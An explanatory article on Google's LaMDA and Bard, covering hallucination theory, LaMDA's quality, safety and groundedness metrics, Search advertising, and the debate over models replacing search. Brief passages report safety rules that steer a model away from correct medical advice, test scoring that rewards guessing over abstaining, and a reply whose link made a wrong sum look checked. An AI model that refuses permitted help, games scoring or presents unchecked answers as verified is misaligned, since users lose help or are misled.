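# LaMDA and Bard: how Google positioned its chat assistant and pursued accuracy as it moved into search

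## What LaMDA and Bard were, and the terms needed to follow them

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a family of conversation programs that Google announced in May 2021. Bard was the public chatbot that Google opened in March 2023 and renamed Gemini in February 2024. It first ran on a small version of LaMDA. Google's main business is its search engine, which does a different job from a chatbot. A classic search engine responds to a question with a ranked list of pages and leaves the user to decide which to believe, while a chatbot answers in finished sentences and doesn't show the user any weighing of pages behind the answer.

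Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that Google's parent company files with US regulators, describes early Search as a way to find web pages "organized into ten blue links". Google kept its chatbot Bard separate from Search at launch. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called Bard "complementary" to Search and pointed users to a "Google it" button for checking its replies. Google has since added generated answers to Search, so an answer and the means of checking it now appear on the same page.

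### The names, in order

| Date | Name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Meena | A research chatbot, the forerunner of LaMDA |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google's family of conversation models, which it demonstrated without a general release |
| March 2023 | Bard | Google's public chatbot |
| December 2023 | Gemini (models) | The model family that Google then brought into Bard |
| February 2024 | Gemini (chatbot) | Google's new name for Bard |
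| 2024 | AI Overviews | Generated summaries that Google places on its search results page |
| 2025 | AI Mode | The part of Google Search in which the user converses with a model |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon | The Gemini models that AI Mode offers as of early December 2026, Neon only to subscribers |

"Gemini" refers both to the chatbot that began as Bard and to the family of models behind that chatbot and the answers in Search. Bard was also distinct from LaMDA, the model that ran the public product for only about two months before Google moved it to a newer model, PaLM 2, in May 2023.

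The models in Search change quickly, so any figure for the accuracy of Google's answers applies only to a particular model and month. Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, announced on 12 November 2026 that Google was bringing Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search worldwide. Subscribers to Google's AI Pro or Ultra plans could also choose another model in AI Mode, which in early November was Gemini 4 Carbon. On 3 December, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*, reported that Neon had become available to them. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, had presented it two weeks earlier as a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis.

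### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The museum first opened in", it computes a probability for every word that might follow, fairly high for "May" or "1931" and close to zero for "banana". It selects a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Hsiao and Collins described this to Bard's first users as "a prediction engine". They added that the program does not always select the most likely word, because that would make the replies dull. The same question can therefore get different answers.

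The probabilities come from training, whose first stage is called pretraining. The program predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. If a fact appears thousands of times in the text, like the capital of France, the likeliest continuation is usually true. If it appears once or never, words of the right *form* are still more probable, such as a year where a year belongs or a Latin name where a Latin name belongs. Hsiao and Collins gave an example from Bard. When asked for easy indoor plants, it gave the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name has the right genus and a plausible form (the American bison is *Bison bison*), so a reader who doesn't know the plant can't spot the error from the sentence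 alone.

Predicting text well is a different aim from stating facts, as Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala pointed out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). After the word "tuna", for example, "sandwich" and "salad" are both good predictions, and neither is true or false. Kalai and Vempala argued that a model that predicts text well should be expected to produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

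Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation runs through a sorting test. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors of the same kind, and try to sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. For spelling the test is easy, because spelling has patterns. Birthdays have none, so for a date that was absent from the training text the sorting is close to a coin toss. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's errors in *writing* statements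 are tied to its errors in *sorting* them:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and the researchers argue that pretraining normally keeps it small. That leaves roughly twice the sorting error. A related result is easier to apply. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. All of this assumes error-free training text, but real text contains errors.

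Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a program to the overall distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in. They reject the explanation that writing one word at a time causes them, because people also speak one word at a time. The theorem covers the model as pretraining leaves it. It doesn't fix the error rate of finished products, which depends a good deal on what developers do after pretraining. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything, for example, would be useless but would make no errors.

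Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that people have chosen or labelled. Companies often pay crowdworkers to write those examples, or to rate and correct the model's replies. As before, the adjustments make the wanted kind of reply more probable. Google fine-tuned LaMDA in this way to improve it on Google's own measures of quality, safety and sourcing. Fine-tuning is a less dependable way to add facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. Developers can also reinforce guessing if they tune a model for high test scores. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting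 ignorance earns zero. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

A fine-tuned model still depends on what its training contained. With retrieval, the system also looks up documents relevant to the question, before or while the model answers, and supplies them to the model along with the question. If the museum's own history page is among them, the most likely word after "opened in" becomes the year on that page. Google Search does this with several lookups at once. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, describes how it can break a complicated question into smaller searches and draw on a wider range of sites. A shopper could ask in one query for a laptop that is light, has a long battery life and can handle video editing. Retrieval also gives the system sources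 to link to. But the lookup may return a page about another museum, or the right page with a mistake in it, and even with a good page the model can write a sentence that the page does not support. Kalai and colleagues hold that their analysis covers retrieval systems too.

### True answers, supported answers and withheld answers

Suppose a fictional Harbour Museum opened in 1931, and someone asks a search assistant when it opened. Here are five replies the assistant might give.

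| Reply | What the linked page contains | Is the answer true? | Does the link support it? | Does the assistant abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | The museum's history, with the year 1931 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "1931" | Ticket prices and today's opening hours | Yes | No | No |
| "1913" | A local blog post with the digits swapped | No | Yes | No |
| "1913" | Ticket prices and today's opening hours | No | No | No |
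| "I could not find the year." | No link | No year to judge | No year to support | Yes |

Accuracy is whether an answer is true, judged against a known correct answer. Citation support is whether the pages an answer links to back it up. Abstention is declining to answer instead of guessing. As the table shows, each can occur without the other two.

The difference matters most to a careful reader. Someone who follows the link from "1931" to the ticket page finds nothing there about the museum's history, and may well discard a correct answer. Someone who follows the link from "1913" to the blog finds the wrong year apparently confirmed, so checking has made things worse. Auditors face the same split. One who compares answers with a list of known facts will pass the unsupported 1931 and fail the blog's 1913, and one who compares answers with their links will do the reverse. Two audits of the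 same system can therefore report very different failure rates without either being mistaken. (Groundedness, one of Google's measures for LaMDA, counts claims that authoritative sources support, which puts it nearer to citation support than to accuracy.)

The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction because it has two definitions. Kalai and colleagues mostly use it for plausible falsehoods, but note that it also commonly means a statement without grounds in the training data or in the text supplied to the model. If the assistant had only the linked page to go on, the blog's 1913 is a hallucination under the first definition, and the unsupported 1931 is a hallucination under the second.

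Abstention also involves a trade-off. Suppose one assistant answers 100 questions like the museum one and gets 80 right, while a more cautious one answers only 70 of them and gets 66 right. The first gives more correct answers, but it also gives 20 wrong ones, compared with 4 from the second. Which is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking, which is presumably less for a museum's opening year than for the dose of a medicine. An assistant can also be too cautious. If the system had retrieved the history page, "I could not find the year" would be a poor reply.

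### How Google Search earns money

Google makes money from search by showing advertisements around the results. Searching is free, and Google earns nothing when someone clicks an ordinary result. In 2025, more than 70% of Alphabet's revenue came from online advertising, and the category it calls "Google Search & other" brought in $224.5 billion of its $402.8 billion total revenue.

Google runs an auction every time someone searches, with separate auctions for different positions on the page. Each advertiser sets a bid, the most it will pay for one click on its ad, and often pays less. Google tells advertisers that its system finds every ad whose keywords match the search, then drops any that are ineligible, such as an ad for a different country. It ranks the rest by Ad Rank, a score that combines the bid with the ad's quality, the context of the search, and other factors, so a high bid alone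 does not guarantee the top position.

Advertisers pay by the click, so revenue depends on the number of clicks and the cost of each. Alphabet publishes the yearly change in both. In 2025 paid clicks rose 6% and the average cost per click rose 7%, which together give growth of about 13% (1.06 × 1.07), matching the growth in Search & other. For the third quarter of 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports increases of 8% and 4% from the company's filing. Those multiply to about 12%, in line with the growth in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026), where Search & other reached $63.35 billion out of $127.58 billion. The click figures also include Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so they measure Search imperfectly, and they don't separate out the searches that produced a generated answer.

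A list of links gives readers a reason to click, and some of the links are ads. A reader who gets the museum's opening year at the top of the page can leave without clicking. The lost ad revenue is probably small in that case, because few advertisers would bid on such a question, but much more ad revenue is at stake when a generated answer is about which laptop to buy. Alphabet warned investors in its 2025 report that with AI Overviews and AI Mode it "may monetize differently" than in the past, which could affect growth and margins. Paid clicks still rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, but that was slower than the 11% gain for the first nine months of the year.

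## How LaMDA was trained to be engaging, safe and sourced, 2020 to 2022

### Meena and its score

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues presented Meena, LaMDA's forerunner, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* in January 2020. Meena could chat about any topic but could not look anything up. It predicted the next turn of a conversation from up to seven earlier turns. It had 2.6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

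A chatbot like Meena is hard to grade, because a remark such as "I love tennis" has no single correct reply. The researchers paid crowdworkers to judge whether each of Meena's replies made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other remarks, so it fails the second test. A reply that mentions Roger Federer passes both. Sensibleness is the percentage of replies that pass the first test, and specificity is the percentage that pass the second. The bot's overall score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), is the average of the two.

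To show why one question was not enough, the researchers wrote a trivial program, GenericBot, that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowdworkers rated 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a research chatbot. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

In free conversation, Meena's SSA was 79%, compared with 56% for the best older chatbots tested and 86% for people talking to each other. About 10 points of Meena's score came from generating 20 replies each time and keeping the most probable one, a method LaMDA would inherit. SSA also rose steadily across versions of Meena as they got better at predicting the next word, which encouraged Google because it suggested that better prediction would keep producing better conversation.

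Factual accuracy played a small part in how Meena was evaluated. The instructions told crowdworkers to mark a reply as not making sense if it seemed factually wrong, but to judge by common sense. The fixed set of 1,477 test conversations also left out factual questions such as how fast a cheetah is. In one published chat, Meena told a user that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "Bovine sciences". Common sense is enough to recognise that joke as untrue, but it would rarely catch a wrong date for a minor sculptor's first exhibition. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) left factuality to later work in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Google's blog post on Meena.

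SSA also gave bots an incentive to guess rather than abstain. "I don't know" scores zero for specificity whether the bot is dodging the question or lacks the answer, so an honest abstention gets half marks at best, while an invented answer can get full marks if the crowdworker doesn't catch it. Kalai and colleagues later criticised the same incentive in most tests of language models.

### The model and its three aims

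In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described Meena's successor in *LaMDA*. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and Google pretrained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's training data contained. Half of the text was conversation from public forums. English Wikipedia, programming sites and a standard collection of web text supplied an eighth each, and other web pages made up the rest. Pretraining took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips. The researchers also trained versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters to test the effect of size alone.

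Google's researchers set three aims for LaMDA: quality, safety and groundedness. For quality, they kept Meena's two questions, whether a reply was sensible and whether it was specific, and added a third, whether it was interesting. They added it because a sensible and specific reply can still be useless. Their example was a bot that, when asked how to throw a ball, advises picking it up and then throwing it. A reply counted as interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was witty, unexpected or insightful. Crowdworkers answered the questions in order, and a reply that failed one automatically failed the rest.

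To collect training data for quality, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic they liked. Five other crowdworkers then labelled each of its replies, and a reply passed a question if at least three of the five marked "yes". (The paper gives the number of turns as 121,000 in its text and 61,000 in its summary table.)

The researchers wrote safety rules in three groups. The first covers harm, including violent content, instructions for dangerous activities, and medical and financial advice. The second covers unfair treatment of people, such as slurs and stereotypes. The third covers misinformation that could cause harm, along with opinions likely to provoke strong disagreement, such as support for a political party.

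These rules only partly concern accuracy. Contradicting medical consensus breaks a rule in the third group, but giving medical advice breaks a rule in the first group even when the advice is correct. The rules therefore pushed LaMDA to avoid such subjects more than to answer correctly. When a tester asked which essential oils would treat a kidney infection, the pretrained model replied "Uranium," while the fine-tuned LaMDA told the tester to see a doctor. In another published conversation, LaMDA gave the correct price of Ford shares at the time, then refused repeated demands to say whether to buy them.

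The safety data came from 8,000 conversations in which people chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics or deliberately tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the rules. Three crowdworkers checked each reply against every rule, and a reply counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on each one. Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 were safe. Crowdworkers marked 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, so falsehood was a small part of what LaMDA was trained to avoid with this data. Some replies fell into more than one category.

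### How LaMDA chose a reply

Google fine-tuned a single model both to write replies and to rate them. Each training example for rating contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0 for the crowdworkers' verdict. In the paper's illustration, "not much" as a reply to "What's up?" gets a 1 for sensible and a 0 for interesting. The model learned to predict the final digit as it would any other text. After training, the probability it gave to a 1 served as a score for replies that no crowdworker had seen. Scoring took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply and had only a few more pieces of text to process.

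With both skills in one model, LaMDA produced a reply in three steps:

1. The model writes several different candidate replies.
2. It scores every candidate for safety, and the system discards those that score below a set threshold.
3. It scores the remaining candidates for quality with the formula below, and the user sees the one with the highest total.

quality score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

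Here P(sensible) is the model's estimate of the probability that crowdworkers would call the reply sensible, and the other two terms work the same way. The researchers gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of the other terms because they found this worked well across their metrics.

Suppose two candidate responses pass the safety filter. The model scores the first 0.9 for sensibleness, 0.4 for specificity and 0.2 for interestingness, and the second 0.75, 0.8 and 0.7.

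First candidate: 3 × 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.3

Second candidate: 3 × 0.75 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.75

The second wins, although the model rates it less likely to make sense. If its other two scores stayed the same, it would keep winning until its sensibleness score dropped below 0.6.

No term in the formula measures truth. Suppose the first candidate reply about the fictional Harbour Museum, which opened in 1931, is "It has been there a long time", and the second is "It opened in 1913 in an old fish market, and the mayor fell into the harbour at the ceremony". The second is more entertaining than the first, which is true but dull, but it is entirely invented. LaMDA's crowdworkers, like Meena's, had instructions to mark down anything that seemed factually wrong by common sense, but they couldn't use common sense to check when a museum opened. "I don't know" would do even worse than the dull reply. It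 can score at most 3, with a perfect score for sensible and nothing for the other two terms, and the fish market story beats that once its sensible score passes 0.5.

Google used LaMDA's quality and safety scores to choose training data as well as to rank replies. It scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the best 800,000, and trained the model further on those. This made LaMDA more likely to write specific, interesting replies in the first place.

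### Three measures of sourcing

Groundedness, the third aim, was Google's answer to the fish market problem. Thoppilan and colleagues defined it along with two companion measures:

- **Groundedness** is the percentage of replies with claims about the external world that authoritative external sources can support, as a share of all replies with such claims.
- **Informativeness** is the percentage of replies that carry supported information about the external world, as a share of *all* replies.
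- **Citation accuracy** is the percentage of replies that cite the web addresses of their sources, as a share of all replies with explicit claims about the external world, leaving out well-known facts such as that horses have four legs.

A model might give 100 replies, 40 of which contain a claim about the world. If sources support 30 of those 40, its groundedness is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and its informativeness is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. If 5 of the 40 contain only well-known facts, the other 35 need a link. If 21 of those 35 have one, citation accuracy is 21 ÷ 35, or 60%.

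A second model chats pleasantly and makes claims in just 4 of its 100 replies, all of them supported. Its groundedness is 100%, but its informativeness is only 4%, and anyone who wants information would prefer the first model. The two numbers should therefore be read together. GenericBot, which never makes a claim, would have an informativeness of zero and no groundedness score. Google's later benchmarks account for uninformative replies within a single score. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes a rule that disqualifies replies which stick to the supplied document but fail to address the request. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) count an answer about an image as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and avoids contradictions.

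"Citation accuracy" is a misleading name. Thoppilan and colleagues describe it as the share of replies that included a link when one was required, so it doesn't measure whether the link supports the claim. A reply that gave a museum's opening year and linked to a page of its ticket prices could still raise the score.

The instructions to crowdworkers also gave groundedness a slightly different meaning from the formal definition. Crowdworkers had to look up every factual claim in a reply and then decide whether the reply was "factually correct". They had to answer "no" if any of the information went against the general consensus in search results, or if a link did not open. An error repeated by many websites could therefore pass as correct. The measure came close to accuracy for subjects that the web covers well, but less close where information on the web is wrong or sparse.

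Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that other Google researchers had a more precise method. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) first ask whether a reader can understand a statement in its context. They then ask whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* is the statement and *P* is the passages the system supplied with it. In their example, *P* gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes because a reader can work out his age from the passage, which never mentions it.

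The two tests differ in who finds the source. In the test by Rashkin and colleagues, the system must supply it, so a reply fails if its source doesn't support it. LaMDA's crowdworkers could search for support themselves, so a reply could count as grounded even if it had a poor link or none. Rashkin and colleagues also decline to judge whether statements are true, since that depends on the quality of the source as well. Thoppilan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that grounding LaMDA's replies in known sources does not guarantee accuracy, but they write that it lets users judge a reply by the reliability of its source.

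### The research loop

To help LaMDA get more facts right, Thoppilan and colleagues gave it a toolset made up of a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system. They also considered building a bigger model, which would memorise more of its training text, but pointed out that some facts change after training, such as Rafael Nadal's age or the current time in California.

The toolset takes one line of text and tries it on all three tools. The calculator returns "7856" for "135+7721", and the translator returns "Bonjour" for "hello in French". The retrieval system returns Rafael Nadal's age for "How old is Rafael Nadal?" and can also return short extracts from web pages with their addresses. A tool that can't parse the line returns nothing.

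LaMDA learned when and how to use these tools from crowdworkers who corrected its statements. Each crowdworker either chatted with LaMDA or read an earlier conversation, and asked three questions about each statement. Does it contain a claim that might need a source? Is the claim about something other than the character LaMDA is playing? ("I baked three cakes last week" needs no source.) Does it go beyond common sense? If any answer was no, the crowdworker marked the statement as good. Otherwise they researched the claim with the toolset, through the same text interface the model would later use. They could then rewrite the statement to match what they found and add the web addresses of their sources.

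Google collected 40,000 turns of this kind from 4,000 conversations. In another 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labelled LaMDA's own searches and rewrites as correct or incorrect, which gave the model examples for ranking its attempts.

If three crowdworkers all said they knew a claim to be true, the researchers treated it as common knowledge and did not require a source. This saved a great deal of effort on obvious facts, such as the number of legs a horse has. But the rule is poor at catching popular misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, because three people may well believe them.

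LaMDA learned two tasks from the corrected conversations. In the first, it takes the conversation and its own draft reply and writes a search query. In the second, it also takes the search result and writes either a corrected reply or another query. For example, if the draft gives Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the corrected reply gives 35. A label at the start of each output sends it to either the toolset or the user, and the process repeats until an output is addressed to the user. The researchers limited the number of queries, to four in their main example, so that the process could not run forever.

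In that example, one of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of the Australian artist Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praised them and added that she was one of the artists who had inspired the Spanish painter Joan Miró. The dates make this very unlikely, though it sounds plausible. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

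The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to the toolset, which returned an extract from the National Gallery of Australia's website about how late in life Gascoigne had begun to exhibit. The model sent the same query again and got the next result, from the same page, which described her as a practitioner of Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. In its final reply, LaMDA dropped Miró and instead told the user about Gascoigne's flower arrangement, with a link to the gallery's page.

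The exchange shows the method at its best, but also how limited the check was. Neither extract contradicted the claim about Miró. According to Thoppilan and colleagues, the model dropped the claim because the search results contained no evidence for it. This rule makes sense for small talk, where one pleasant fact about an artist can replace another. It helps less when the user asks a direct question, such as whether Gascoigne influenced Miró, because a different fact about her would not answer the question.

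The paper's appendix includes conversations that went less well. A user asked when Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, had landed on the moon. LaMDA replied that there was no evidence that he had, and linked to a history site. A few turns later it told the same user that Gagarin had brought back moon rock. In another conversation, LaMDA correctly added a seven-digit number to a nine-digit one, presumably with the calculator. The user then asked how many apples would remain if someone with 184,624 gave away 18,371. LaMDA first answered 164,292, but the correct answer is 166,253. When the user rephrased the question, LaMDA answered 6 and linked to a page on a question-and-answer website, which made the wrong answer look checked.

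### Results

The researchers tested each aim on a different set of conversations. They reused Meena's 1,477 conversations to test quality. To test safety, they used 1,458 turns held back from conversations in which people tried to provoke LaMDA. They tested groundedness on 784 turns from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a published collection of conversations on many topics. The model wrote the next reply each time, and crowdworkers judged it. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed. "Pretrained" means before any fine-tuning, and "LaMDA" means after all of it, including the research loop.

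| Model and number of parameters | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Pretrained, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Pretrained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety only, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
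| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Making the pretrained model larger did little for safety. The researchers had expected this, because the pretraining text contains both safe and unsafe examples. A pretrained model almost 70 times larger scored only 3.2 points higher on safety, whereas fine-tuning the smallest model raised its score by 9 points. The researchers also estimated that a pretrained model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match the 92.3% that LaMDA reached on sensibleness through fine-tuning.

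Groundedness depended much more on size. Even with the toolset, the smallest LaMDA scored 53.0%, below the largest pretrained model with no tools. Citation accuracy for the largest LaMDA was 65%, so about a third of the replies that needed a link had none. Google later launched Bard on a lighter version of LaMDA, so the 137-billion-parameter model's scores may not apply to Bard.

Most of the improvement in groundedness came before the research loop was added. The largest model's score rose 15.3 points, from 57.9% to 73.2%, and 10 of those points came from fine-tuning for quality and safety, when the model had no tools. Thoppilan and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that crowdworkers marked down replies that seemed factually wrong, so the model learned to avoid at least the obvious errors.

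The scores also show what the loop itself changed. Groundedness is the number of supported replies divided by the number that make any claim about the world, while informativeness divides the same supported replies by all replies. Dividing informativeness by groundedness therefore gives the share of replies that made any claim about the world. For LaMDA that is 62.3 ÷ 73.2, or about 85%. The next table applies this calculation to the three versions of the largest model.

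| Out of 100 replies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 41.3 | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety only | 50.5 | 23.9 | 25.6 |
| LaMDA, with the research loop | 62.3 | 22.8 | 14.9 |

LaMDA made claims more often than either earlier version, so it did not raise its groundedness by saying less. But the research loop barely reduced the number of replies with unsupported claims, and the drop from 23.9 to 22.8 is within the margin of error for a test of 784 replies. Instead, about 12 more replies in every 100 contained supported information, and replies with no claims became rarer. The loop removed a false claim in the Gascoigne conversation, but the totals show that this was not typical.

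An unsupported claim in nearly 23 of every 100 replies would be a lot for a product that people use to find information. But the figure probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary conversation. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) noted in *LaMDA*, Google's blog post on the paper, that the test sets for safety and groundedness were "especially difficult" by design.

Thoppilan and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to write replies to a sample of the same conversations. LaMDA scored higher than the crowdworkers on interestingness and came close to them on several other measures, but it scored well below them on safety and groundedness. It was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools but far less informative than those with them. The second comparison is fairer because LaMDA also had search tools.

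Even that comparison sets a lower bar than comparing LaMDA with a well-informed person who is trying to help. The researchers warned that the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write good replies, and that it is hard to be very interesting for a small fee. Yet even these crowdworkers, when given a search tool, were still much better than LaMDA at groundedness, which means making claims that sources support.

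A smaller experiment tested LaMDA in two roles. The researchers started one conversation with a greeting from "Mount Everest", which was enough to make LaMDA answer as the mountain, and prepared another version to recommend music. Crowdworkers counted a reply as helpful only if their own research showed it was correct and they found it useful. In the Everest role, they rated 65% of LaMDA's replies helpful, compared with 18% of the pretrained model's. In the music role, the figures were 57% and 31%. Both models stayed in character more often than they were helpful, in at least 84% of replies. In about 30% of its replies as Everest, LaMDA gave facts that crowdworkers could not trace to a known source.

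### Limits of the study

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their progress on groundedness was limited to simple questions of fact, and they left more complex reasoning to later work. Even after fine-tuning, LaMDA could misreport what an authoritative source contained, make up details about the user, or repeatedly promise to answer a question later.

The labels had weaknesses too. The researchers made only limited checks of crowdworkers' ratings against experts' ratings. This matters most for groundedness, because an expert might reject a claim that looks fine after a quick search. The researchers also did not study where crowdworkers disagreed with one another. All the fine-tuning and test data was in English, the safety rules assumed an American setting, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers. The safety score combined every rule into one number, so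 the 95.2% does not show how many unsafe replies were misinformation and how many were insults.

The labelled data behind these gains amounted to less than 0.001% of the data used in pretraining, and the researchers expected more of it to bring further improvement. They presented the result as a recipe for making "LaMDAs" rather than a finished product, one that Google could eventually use to produce versions ready for particular uses.

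## Why Google demonstrated LaMDA but did not release it, 2021 to 2022

### The 2021 demonstration

Google first showed LaMDA in public on 18 May 2021 at Google I/O, its annual developers' conference, eight months before it published the results above. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, introduced conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. According to CRN's *CEO Sundar Pichai's 11 Top Remarks At Google I/O 2021* (2021), he was impressed that LaMDA brought up the New Horizons spacecraft and the coldness of space, although nobody had written those lines for it. He also described failures in which LaMDA sometimes had Pluto doing flips or playing fetch with the moon, and sometimes didn't keep the conversation going.

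Google presented free-flowing conversation as LaMDA's strength in the accompanying blog post, *LaMDA: our breakthrough conversation technology* (2021). The post's example of a good reply to someone who has just started guitar lessons mentions the speaker's mother's vintage Martin guitar. The reply is sensible and specific, but it would be false if LaMDA gave it, because LaMDA has no mother.

Google wrote in the same post that it cared "a lot about factuality", which language models often struggle with, and that it was investigating ways to make LaMDA's replies correct as well as compelling. Google gave no measure of factuality and set no target for it. Even so, Pichai told the conference that Google looked forward to adding better conversation features to Search, Google Assistant and its office software.

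The demonstration suited a model at that stage, because a mistake is usually funny when the model is speaking as a planet. But in the written version of the speech, Google (2021) suggested that a student could use LaMDA to learn about space. A student would know that Pluto's flips were invented but could easily believe a wrong year for the New Horizons fly-by.

### Should a model answer in place of a search engine?

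Also in May 2021, four Google researchers asked in *Rethinking Search* whether a language model could replace a search engine's index (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). Their proposal was more radical than adding conversation to Search. Like the index at the back of a book, a search engine's index lists the pages on which each word appears. A conventional search engine looks up candidate pages in its index, scores them and shows them in order.

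Metzler and colleagues argued that someone who asks about the health benefits and risks of red wine would like an expert's answer, but a ranked list of results leaves that person to read and weigh the sources. A language model can write the answer, but they called such models "dilettantes" because they learn statements without learning which documents the statements came from. A model may have learned that the sky is blue and still be unable to cite a page that supports it.

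Metzler and colleagues proposed to fix this with a "corpus model" trained jointly on words and document identifiers. If a user requested pages about red wine, it would produce identifiers, but if the user asked a question about red wine, it would write an answer that cited identifiers as references, much as a good Wikipedia article cites its sources. They wanted answers as good as a human expert's, whether or not the model understood anything, because they thought real understanding would require artificial general intelligence.

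"Rethinking Search" acknowledged that nobody knew how to give billions of documents their own identifiers, or how to add new pages without retraining the model. It said hallucination was likely to remain a problem, and warned that a system which wrote its answer first and found citations afterwards could produce citations that did not fit. A note on the first page described the paper as a research proposal and "not the roadmap for any Google product or service".

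The best objection to the corpus model is that an identifier recalled from training is still a prediction. The model could produce a plausible but wrong reference, just as Bard later gave a plausible but wrong Latin name for the ZZ plant. LaMDA's research loop avoided part of this problem by running a search. Google's generated answers in 2026 also rely on searches, so the index is still in use.

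Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington objected to the whole idea in *Situating Search* (2022), which responded to Metzler and colleagues, the LaMDA demonstration and MUM, another Google model announced in 2021 for complicated searches. They acknowledged that these were not a single plan and that Google had released few details about any of them.

Their technical argument was that a model cannot learn what is absent from its training data, and that text alone contains the form of language but not its meaning. A model trained only on text would therefore have nothing to reason with, and would get a sum right only by happening to assemble the right string. They concluded that such a model was not a trustworthy source of information, and that a conversational manner would make people trust it more than they should.

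The claim about reasoning looks weak now that language models have become very good at mathematics. It was also partly misdirected, since Metzler and colleagues promised answers of expert quality and made no claim about understanding. The warning about trust doesn't depend on that claim, because a model that is excellent at mathematics can still make up someone's birthday.

Shah and Bender put more weight on a different argument, about why people search. They borrowed a scheme from the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and others, which sorts searches by four either-or questions:

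- Is the person looking for a known item, or scanning a range of items?
- Do they want to choose something, or to learn?
- Can they specify what they want, or only recognise it?
- Do they want the information itself, or a description of what is available?

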